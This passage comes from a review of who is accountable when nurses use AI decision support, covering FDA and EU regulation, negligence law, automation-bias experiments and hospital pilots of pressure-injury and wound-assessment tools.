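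Bodies outside the United States take a similar position in less detail. In its 2021 Code of Ethics, the International Council of Nurses, a federation of national nursing associations, holds nurses personally accountable for their practice and expects them to ensure that AI and care robots support human relationships without replacing them. Under the 2018 edition of the Code set by the UK regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, nurses must delegate only tasks within the other person's competence, supervise adequately and confirm that the outcome meets the required standard. These duties concern delegation to other people, so they leave the same gap when work is given to software.

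### When American law treats decision support as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory or monitoring equipment.
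2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count as health professionals under the exemption. It does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients or family caregivers, although the FDA does not enforce device rules against all such software.

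The fourth condition matters most for accountability because it depends on somebody being able to check the software. The FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, and how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the output should show the relevant information and anything missing or unexpected. In one of the agency's examples, the software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The suggestion is not urgent and the model was trained on 100,000 cases, but the software fails the condition because the user can't see which variables influenced the suggestion or whether the test data resemble her own patients.

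Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition no matter how well the vendor explains it. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency's examples show that this brings many tools nurses use under device regulation.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
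|---|---|---|
| Warning that two drugs interact | Exempt if the user can review the basis | Compares the record with accepted references |
| Suggestion to assess pain before discharge | Exempt if the user can review the basis | Uses ordinary medical information |
| Estimate of future cardiovascular risk | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A single output, but not urgent |
| The same estimate for the next 24 hours | Device | Short time horizon |
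| Sepsis alert based on the patient's record | Device | Urgent alarm about a specific condition |
| Deterioration alert based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Device | Urgent, and analyses a pattern |
| Software that classifies a skin lesion from a photograph | Device | Analyses a medical image |

Wound software that works from photographs would presumably be a device for the same reason as the lesion classifier. It is harder to tell whether a score for falls or pressure injuries is a device, because the FDA gives no example of one and the answer could depend on how soon the nurse is supposed to act.

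The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the earlier interpretation, from 2022, had drawn criticism. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically failed software for time-critical decisions under the third condition, but left it in at least one place, possibly by oversight. The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference of this kind. The change makes little difference for nurses, because urgency still counts against the software under the fourth condition.

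The FDA regulates sepsis alerts partly because it doubts that nurses have time to check them, while the ANA holds nurses accountable even if the alert is wrong. These positions are legally compatible because device regulation does not decide who is at fault when a patient is harmed, and the FDA's guidance is not binding. But if a hospital claimed that a nurse should have reviewed an alert before acting on it, the nurse's lawyer could reasonably cite the FDA's view of time pressure.

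The nurse's position may be worse with exempt software. No regulator has to examine the tool before a hospital installs it, on the theory that a professional can review each recommendation. The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to enable that review, so the tool can stay exempt even if nurses on a busy ward never open the explanation.

### Oversight duties in Europe

European data protection law limits how far a hospital can automate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) point out in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that official guidance applies this to decisions about access to health services. Human involvement must also be meaningful, which means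 the person must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A nurse who signs off triage levels she can't change would not meet this requirement.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including emergency triage systems and the AI in many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

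These duties complement the American professional codes. The ANA holds the nurse accountable, while the AI Act requires her employer to give her the means to exercise control. But the Act doesn't limit how many patients or alerts she handles, so a hospital could meet its requirements on training and authority and still leave her too little time to use either.

Hospitals do not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect in July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

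### Reserving the title of nurse

Some American states restrict the professional titles and terms that AI may use. Oregon's House Bill 2748, from 2025, prohibits nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using the title of nurse or related titles such as registered nurse and nursing assistant. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is broader and bars companies from developing or deploying AI that uses terms, letters or phrases to suggest that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice.

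These laws protect patients from being misled and protect the profession's name, but they do not reserve the work for nurses. A company could comply by renaming the caller and leaving the rest of its automated calling service unchanged. The laws also do not determine who answers for a wrong instruction given during the call.

### How a court would judge the nurse

There appears to be no reported judgment yet on whether a nurse was negligent because she followed, or overrode, a machine-learning model. Courts would have to start with the ordinary law of negligence. In English law, under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, a practitioner is not negligent if she acted in line with a practice that a responsible body of her peers accepts. The later *Bolitho* case added that the court must be satisfied that their opinion has a logical basis.

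For software, the test is what other responsible nurses would have done with the same alert, patient and workload. If the hospital had told its staff that the model outperformed them, many would have followed it. Holm and colleagues give the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose guideline directs her to use an AI system for chest pain. The system estimates a 76% likelihood of one condition, and the patient's symptoms broadly fit that diagnosis. She gives the recommended treatment, but the patient has a much less likely condition for which that treatment is dangerous.

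A doctor who follows an AI system's wrong advice may well be negligent under the standard principles if a specialist would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues argue that time pressure and the instruction to trust the system set her up to fail. Overruling it may feel much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They accept that a clinician who follows obviously flawed advice can be negligent, but doubt that even conscientious staff will catch most of a good system's errors. They wrote about doctors, but a nurse has even less standing to depart from a protocol.

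As decision support software improves, fewer patients suffer harm, but those who do find it harder to prove negligence because following the software becomes easier to defend. Nurses could instead have to defend overriding it, especially if the override turns out badly and is logged. A nurse can partly protect herself by writing down what she saw at the bedside that the model could not take into account.

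A patient can also sue the hospital, as the nurse's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care. This suits cases in which the real fault lies in a protocol or in staffing. Suing the developer is harder. Holm and colleagues list several obstacles under product liability law, which requires a defective product but no proof of negligence:

- Some legal systems may not count pure software as a product.
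- The hospital bought the software, while the law often protects mainly the consumer.
- A court may treat the clinician as an intermediary who stands between the product and the harm.
- An unsystematic error does not show that the software is defective if comparable systems make errors just as often.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with the first of these obstacles by counting software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The last obstacle would remain in most places. Two models that each identify 97% of patients with a cancer may miss different patients, so a case that one caught and the other missed does not show that the other was defective.

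### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame in such a case. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. Neither the developers nor the operator of a learning system can fully predict its behaviour, so when it causes harm, nobody meets those conditions. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that no one will answer for some of the harm they cause.

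The best reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A hospital that installs an alert with 80% sensitivity knows the alert will miss about one in five deteriorating patients, though not which ones. The hospital can answer for accepting that rate, for telling nurses to rely on the alert and for not arranging another check. This reply settles most of the question of who is responsible when someone has measured the error rate locally. It is weaker when nobody has, or when the model's behavior has changed since the last test, though the hospital can still answer for failing to check.

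The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that people would blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. The two arguments fit together, because an institution that can't find anyone truly responsible has a strong incentive to blame whoever was most directly involved.

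A nurse is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. She is at the bedside, her name is on the record and she could lose her licence. Nurses have said in interviews that they fear being blamed this way. But a nurse has more control than the metaphor implies, because she can examine the patient and call a doctor whatever the score. She would have less reason to do so if following the software were always an excuse. The better answer to Elish is to hold the nurse accountable in proportion to the time, information and authority she had. That requires an inquiry to examine staffing and protocols as closely as it examines her. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often.

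### Compensation without fault

No-fault compensation schemes pay injured patients without deciding who was to blame. The patient has to show only that the outcome of care was unexpected and harmful. She does not have to find out why the software failed, whether the nurse should have noticed, or which of several organisations to sue. Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the existing case for these schemes, because learned models make those questions the hardest to answer. Staff also have less reason to hide an error if reporting it doesn't expose them to a lawsuit.

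New Zealand has had a public compensation scheme since 1974. Injured patients can't sue for damages, but they receive payments from public funds for treatment injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. From 1992 until a 2005 reform, they also had to show medical error. The 2005 reform gave more patients access to compensation and raised its cost.

Cost is the most common reason other countries have not followed. Critics also argue that a no-fault scheme gives hospitals and developers less reason to prevent errors. Holm and colleagues respond that the fund could take over patients' claims and recover money from developers whose design was at fault, and that patients could still sue for negligence over a clear breach of duty. This would preserve some deterrence, but to recover anything the fund would have to prove the same technical faults that the patient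 could not prove. The fund would have more money and expertise than the patient, but the model would be just as hard to explain.

If an alert leads a nurse to start a harmful treatment, the injury is plainly a result of care, but if no alert appears and the patient dies of sepsis, someone has to decide whether the death was an unexpected outcome of care or the ordinary course of the disease. New Zealand's test takes the patient's underlying health into account, so claims over missed alerts could be among the hardest to settle.

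Holm and colleagues limit their proposal to software that advises, leaving out systems that decide or act by themselves. Their argument seems at least as strong for those systems, since the nurse has less opportunity to prevent an error. In either case, the proposal would not protect her licence, because a compensation fund determines who pays, and a nursing board could still ask why she did not go to the bedside.

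## Experiments on how nurses decide with AI advice

Under both professional codes and negligence law, nurses are expected to notice at least some of the software's errors. Researchers can test whether they do by giving participants cases with known outcomes and AI advice that is sometimes bad. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran such a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

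### The Ohio State experiment

Participants monitored patients remotely and reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. Each case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by the researchers themselves, the experiment compared four conditions:

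- no AI
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

For each case, participants rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they rated emergencies high and other cases low. The researchers compared this with how well participants performed without AI.

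The resulting percentages describe changes in the gap between average ratings for emergencies and for other patients, not shares of patients or of correct answers. In an invented example, participants without AI rate emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss would reverse it, and participants would worry slightly more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

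Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate. With the most misleading predictions, they performed 96% to 120% worse, so at best they could barely tell the two groups apart. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse. Neither account gives figures for predictions between these extremes, so their effect is unclear.

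Participants without AI easily handled cases that were hard for the algorithm. But when a misleading prediction accompanied those same cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, so they did not make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants lacked effort or consciously left the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to try harder would not help much.

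An average can hide this problem. At the midpoints of the two ranges, participants performed 60% better with a very accurate prediction and 108% worse with a very misleading one. A tool that made nine very accurate predictions for every five very misleading ones would leave average performance roughly unchanged. Many tools probably have a better ratio and would raise the average, but the losses would still fall on particular patients, and missing an emergency usually does more harm than worrying about a stable patient.

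The researchers propose that developers and hospitals should, at a minimum, test people and AI together and include cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly (summarised in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). Most research on AI in nursing tests only the model, so it doesn't meet the requirement to test people and AI together.

The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced nurses would respond, and most of the students were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but few participants had much of it. Participants had no treatment to give, so the experiment measured their concern rather than their actions. They also could not reassess the patient, whereas a nurse who is too relaxed about a patient at first may still notice the problem an hour later. The percentages show how strongly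 a prediction can influence judgement, but not how often patients would come to harm.

### Why the explanations hardly mattered

The annotations were meant to show participants the evidence so they could judge the patient for themselves, but adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

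Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping in some cases and misleading in others. Software that offers no conclusion can therefore still influence a nurse through the data it highlights.

Written explanations can mislead too. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, but the correct ones did not significantly raise it. As beginners, the students may have lacked the knowledge to spot errors in a plausible explanation.

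Some evidence suggests that explanations help people who have that knowledge. Digital Health Insights reports that when physicians received explanations from a language model, their confidence better matched whether they were right, though they were not necessarily more accurate. This could be useful on a ward, because a nurse who recognises that she is unsure can ask for help.

These findings weaken the case for exempting software from American device rules on the grounds that a professional can review the basis of its recommendation. That review is a safeguard only if it changes what the professional does when the recommendation is wrong. In the Ohio State experiment, the evidence was on the screen but made almost no difference once the red bar appeared. Nurses might have given the evidence more weight if the prediction had been less prominent or had appeared only after they read the chart.

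### Wound photographs and the value of experience

Nurses regularly assess wounds, and a photograph represents this task more fully than a chart represents a deteriorating patient. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to look for maceration, which is skin damage caused by prolonged moisture, in photographs of wounds. Participants first assessed six images unaided and then six with AI recommendations (Kücking, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*). Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen.

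Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones significantly reduced accuracy. A tenfold increase in odds would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 91%, or from 80% to about 98%.

*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, an analysis of unaided assessments by the same group, found that health professionals were right 79.3% of the time and the AI model 90%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professionals with a relevant formal qualification did better, as did those who were confident in their diagnoses. Work experience made no significant difference.

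Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites the wound experiment as showing that longer work experience made people less susceptible to incorrect recommendations, with an odds ratio of 1.89. Experienced staff may therefore be more useful as a check on the software than their unaided accuracy suggests.

The wound experiment had no separate control group, so practice on the first six images may have affected how participants did on the next six. Participants also saw only six recommendations, which gave them little chance to discover how unreliable the advice was. A wound nurse who uses a tool every week will see whether the wounds heal and may learn which kinds of recommendation to doubt.

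Experiments in medical imaging suggest that experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points among students and 13.4 among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students, twice the 4.8-point drop among all participants. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience protected readers only late in their careers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the accuracy of moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong, almost as large a drop as among beginners.

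Tajima tried to calculate how accurate software must be before nurses can use it safely. The model calculates the error rate by multiplying the probability that a nurse follows the software by the probability that the software is wrong. For a novice with a complex task, it predicts an error rate of about 41% if the software is right half the time and 26% if it is right 70% of the time. To bring the error rate below 10%, the software must be right about 89% of the time. In the model, a novice follows software of that accuracy in about 94% of cases.

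The 89% figure is not a suitable standard for buying software. The data on how often people follow AI came from online workers who used software to predict the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity mainly on theoretical grounds. Tajima also assumes in the main model that a nurse who ignores the software is always right. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations and wants researchers to test the model's assumptions with nurses. Until that testing is done, a hospital cannot reliably estimate from a model's accuracy how many errors its nurses will make.

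### Does responsibility make people check?

Hospitals often respond to the risk of automation bias by reminding staff that they remain responsible. The best test of such a reminder comes from outside health care. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to play personnel managers. In each of two tasks, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task's ratings, overrating two unsuitable applicants and underrating a suitable one.

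One group received only basic instructions. The researchers told a second group that similar systems had made errors and that they must check all relevant information. They told a third group that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The software recorded which pages each participant opened.

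| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed applicant pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first task (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second task (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

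The responsible group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. According to the log, however, they had not checked it significantly more than the group with basic instructions. Similarly, if a hospital asks nurses to confirm that they have reviewed a score, they could confirm it sincerely without doing any extra checking.

The warning had more effect. In the first task, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as the group with basic instructions. Its members rated their decisions significantly more highly, but the decisions were no better. Part of the reason may be that the planted errors were visible only in the applicants' profiles, while the warned group's significant increase in checking in the second task was in transcripts of chatbot interviews. People given a general warning can check more and still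 not know where the software is likely to be wrong.

Across all groups, participants who spent more time on the profiles tended to choose more suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. This suggests that checking helped, but more careful people may choose better anyway. The task was also fairly easy. Every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement.

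The experiment is better evidence about reminders than about accountability. The students risked only an awkward conversation, whereas nurses can lose their licences and know this without being reminded. Kupfer and colleagues also cite a flight-simulation study in which people who were responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions did check more. Other research they cite found that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible only for the outcome. Nurses may therefore check more if their manager asks whether they examined the patient than if the manager asks only why the patient died.

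Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias much either. In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Nurses often check high-risk drugs in pairs, but this finding gives some reason to doubt that the second nurse would catch a wrong prediction if both had seen it.

Warnings have worked better in a simpler medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced how much they adopted its bias. The samples consisted of cells in two colours, so the students could see the evidence against a wrong classification. A nurse looking at a sepsis score often has no evidence that clear.

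Seeing a system fail may be more effective than any warning. In simulated process control, people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting occasional errors in working software and telling users when they miss one. This would put patients at risk on a ward, but an instructor could do it safely in a simulator, where nurses could also learn which kinds of patient the model tends to get wrong.

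### Changing the nurse's role

No trial appears to have randomised nurses between assistance and delegated responsibility. In such a trial, both groups would see the same patients and predictions, but one would decide whether to call the emergency team, while the other would supervise software that called the team unless they cancelled the call. Existing experiments mostly vary the advice and leave the decision with the participant. For example, in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations in 21 written cases. Because participants make every decision, experiments of this kind cannot show whether nurses become more or less watchful when the software acts by default.

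A few studies test changes to when the software gives advice or when the clinician sees it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested software that hides predictions likely to be unreliable and tells the user when it does. In the study, 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated simulated hospital patients without AI, with ordinary AI predictions, and with the selective version. Hiding the unreliable predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate predictions did to the clinicians' decisions.

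The method assumes that clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would without the AI. On a ward, a hidden prediction could instead reassure the nurse, as the absence of an alert can. A message that the model cannot assess a patient should therefore be clearly different from the silence that follows when it has assessed the patient and found nothing.

Another approach is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the software's output. Several experiments outside medicine suggest that this reduces reliance on incorrect advice. The clinical evidence partly conflicts with this. In the analysis of 52 studies mentioned earlier, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found a greater benefit when clinicians viewed the case and the AI output at the same time.

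The two findings may be compatible. A nurse who has committed to a judgement is harder to mislead but may be slower to accept a correction when the software is right. If so, the better order depends on how often the software is right in cases the nurse gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also compared separate studies, which differed in more than the order of work. A direct test with nurses would need to measure both how often early commitment prevents errors and how often it leads nurses to reject useful advice.

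### How the division of work affects patients' trust

Patients seem to have a clearer preference about the order. In two online experiments in Germany, Schaffernak and colleagues (2026, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*) asked members of the public to imagine being patients at four eye consultations. The clinicians in these vignettes were physicians, so the results may not apply to nurses.

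In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the physician used no AI, AI that highlighted features of the retinal images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the score with a suggested diagnosis differed significantly from the others. In written comments, many participants worried that physicians would rely too much on the AI, and some wanted the physician to reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output.

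The second experiment tested this idea with 570 people. Some read about a physician who looked at the images and the AI output together, and others read about one who made an independent assessment first.

| What the physician used | When | Trust in the decisions (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI that highlighted features | With the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
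| AI that highlighted features | After own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI that suggested a diagnosis | With the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI that suggested a diagnosis | After own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the physician saw it together with the images. If the physician made an assessment first, trust was not significantly lower than with highlighting. The physician also had to tell the patient about that assessment, so a hospital that had physicians assess first without telling patients would probably gain no trust.

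The differences were modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust, perhaps because every consultation ended with a worrying result and people preferred to be safe. Participants averaged about 25 years old, most were women, and many were part-time students. They poorly represent the older patients who make up much of a hospital ward. They also did not learn whether the AI agreed with the physician, which other studies have found to affect trust.

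The order of work may also affect how people judge a clinician who overrides the software. Schaffernak and colleagues cite an experiment in which laypeople judging a fictitious malpractice case were harder on a physician who rejected correct AI advice if the physician had read the scan only once, with the advice in view, than if the physician had first read it without the advice. This suggests that a nurse who records her own assessment before looking at the software's score may be easier to defend if she overrides the score and turns out to be wrong.

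Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether any use of AI lowers patients' trust in a clinician. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* reports that even administrative use lowered patients' ratings of a physician's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. But in the second German experiment, highlighting raised trust compared with no AI. The German participants read how the physician used the AI, which may have reassured them more than a bare mention would.

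A clinician's presence also matters to people choosing AI-assisted care. NEJM Clinician describes an experiment in which 3,000 American adults compared versions of a visit where AI diagnosed a rash. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, but that accuracy mattered more than any other feature. Hospitals could draw the wrong lesson from this, because a nurse's presence may make patients more comfortable with AI even if she has no time to check what it does.

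Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied a role closer to nursing. Their 166 participants watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot, in which a technician worked alone, asked an AI for help or had an AI monitoring the scan automatically. Participants rated the technician's expertise highest when the AI monitored the scan automatically. Professionals may therefore seem less expert when they are seen asking an AI for help than when it checks their work automatically, which could discourage nurses from consulting a tool in front of patients.

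Kim and colleagues then combined these results with an earlier experiment on academic advising. After an error, people rated the human expert lower on all eight measures the two experiments shared, including trust and willingness to use the expert again. In the ultrasound experiment, the technician always corrected the error and finished the scan successfully. Trust in the AI changed comparatively little with the expert's performance. If patients react to nurses in the same way, they will lose some trust in a nurse whose mistake the software catches, even if the mistake causes no harm.

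## Trials and evaluations of systems in use

The experiments do not show how nurses use a working system with real patients, or whether fewer patients come to harm as a result. A few hospitals have measured some of this. Their systems range from a list of patients at risk, which leaves everything else to the nurse, to software that telephones patients and passes only the difficult calls to nurses.

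### A morning list of patients at risk

Until 2023, nurses at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, filled in a pressure injury risk form for each patient twice a week. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a model that estimates this risk every day, tried on three general wards. The model uses data already in the health record, such as age, mobility, medication and laboratory results. On past records, it predicted pressure injuries better than the form did.

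Nurses, usually as a group at the morning meeting, saw the flagged patients on a web page. The hospital expected them to weigh each prediction against their own judgement and write a care plan with preventive measures for patients at risk.

Over eight weeks, the model assessed 428 admissions and flagged 128 of them (30%) at least once. Nurses wrote a care plan for 101 of the 128, which Spoon and colleagues report as nearly 80% follow-up. But nurses had written 29 of these plans before the first alert. Of the other 99 flagged patients, 72 got a plan afterwards (54 of them within 48 hours) and 27 never did. Some of the 72 might have got a plan without an alert, but the study had no comparison ward to test this.

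Nurses also wrote plans for 43 of the 300 patients the model never flagged. They were evidently still looking for risk themselves, at least while the tool was new. The pilot did not measure how many patients developed a pressure injury, so it is unknown whether 43 plans were enough.

The web page showed a green tick once a nurse had created a care plan, but the project team found that some plans contained no preventive measures. They changed the page so that the tick appeared only if the plan included such measures. Bainbridge had seen the same weakness in operators' logs.

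The team did not record why each of the 27 patients went without a plan, but it did note nurses' objections. Some thought a flagged patient was at low risk. Others believed the model detected existing injuries, so an alert for a patient with healthy skin looked like a mistake. A few saw no point in registering a risk before there was a wound, and many regarded the care plan as paperwork. One nurse asked how much thinking was left to her if she began each shift with "pre-chewed" predictions.

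Most nurses who had disagreed with the model came to agree with it after a team member went through the patient's risk factors. The model may well have been right in these cases, but the people explaining it had helped to build or introduce it, and nurses may have found it awkward to keep disagreeing.

Nurses who still disagreed with an alert could not dismiss it. One complained that the exclamation mark stayed next to the patient's name. The hospital's rules allowed her to override the model, but on the screen a deliberate override looked the same as neglect. If the patient later developed a pressure injury, the record would count against her unless she had written down her reasons elsewhere.

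The project team updated the page or the model five times during the pilot. They lowered the alert threshold and added predictors that nurses had suggested, including oxygen therapy. These changes probably improved the tool, but the 428 admissions did not all go through the same model. Team members also attended the morning meetings during each ward's first two weeks, and follow-up may fall once nobody is there to ask about it.

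### An app that drafts the wound assessment

An app at LMU Hospital in Munich does part of the assessment itself. The German research project KIADEKU developed it to distinguish pressure injuries from incontinence-associated dermatitis, a skin inflammation caused by urine or stool. The two can look alike early on, but pressure injuries call for relieving pressure, while dermatitis calls for protecting the skin from moisture.

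*Controlled Pilot Intervention Study on the Effects of an AI‐Based Application* (Pinnekamp, Rentschler and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype wound app without approval as a medical device. The nurse photographs the wound and enters the patient's mobility, continence and sensation. The app then fills in the wound's type, severity category and other features, but hides a predicted type if its confidence is below 80% and a predicted category if it is below 60%. The nurse must confirm or correct every entry. Nurses learned in training that the app's predictions could be wrong.

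*Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis* (Pinnekamp, Priester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 88 observed wound care sessions, 45 with the usual documentation and 43 with an AI-based app. The researchers expected the app to save time, reduce the nurses' workload and improve adherence to guidelines.

| | Usual documentation | With the app |
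|---|---|---|
| Average time for care and documentation | 9.2 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Nurses' rating of task load (0 to 100) | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Guideline criteria met (out of 5) | 3.36 | 3.91 |
| Tested whether red skin turned white under pressure, or had no need to | 62% | 88% |
| Identified the type of wound correctly | 91% | 88% |
| Identified the severity category correctly, given the right type | 32% | 66% |

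Care took 3.65 minutes longer with the app (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 5.89). Nurses were new to the app and may also have documented more, so the difference could shrink with practice. Their task load did not change significantly.

Nurses who used the app were better than those without it at assigning severity categories but not at identifying the type of wound, even though the app's own predictions were fairly good for wound type and poor for severity. Pinnekamp and colleagues suggest that the app's descriptions of each category may have helped more than its predictions did. The app also asked for the result of the pressure test, which probably explains why more nurses did one. A paper form with the same prompts and descriptions might have achieved much of the same improvement.

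The improvement in guideline adherence is also uncertain. It was statistically significant in a direct comparison of the two groups, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, only the type of ward predicted adherence. The groups were not randomised, they worked months apart, and the observers knew who had the app.

It is also not obvious what counts as a correct category. In *Nursing-centered development of an AI-based decision support system*, Majjouti, Priester and colleagues (2025) report that when three experts independently classified images for the project, their agreement on dermatitis categories was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinical study used one team member's bedside judgement as the standard of correctness. If experts disagree this much, a nurse who rejects the app's category may be as right as the app, and it would be hard for an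 inquiry to establish which was wrong.

The study excluded patients who had two kinds of wound too close together to photograph separately. These are some of the hardest cases for nurses, who would still have to manage them without the app.

### A score built from nurses' worry

Experienced nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic asked nurses to rate their worry about each patient and found that high ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A hospital could use such ratings directly, but nurses would have to enter them every shift.

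CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University and other American institutions, infers nurses' worry from what they already record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses once flagged concerns on paper charts by circling a value in red or putting coloured paper at the front. Electronic records have no equally visible place for such flags, and other staff rarely read the comments where nurses now note their concerns.

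Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, describes how charting becomes a score:

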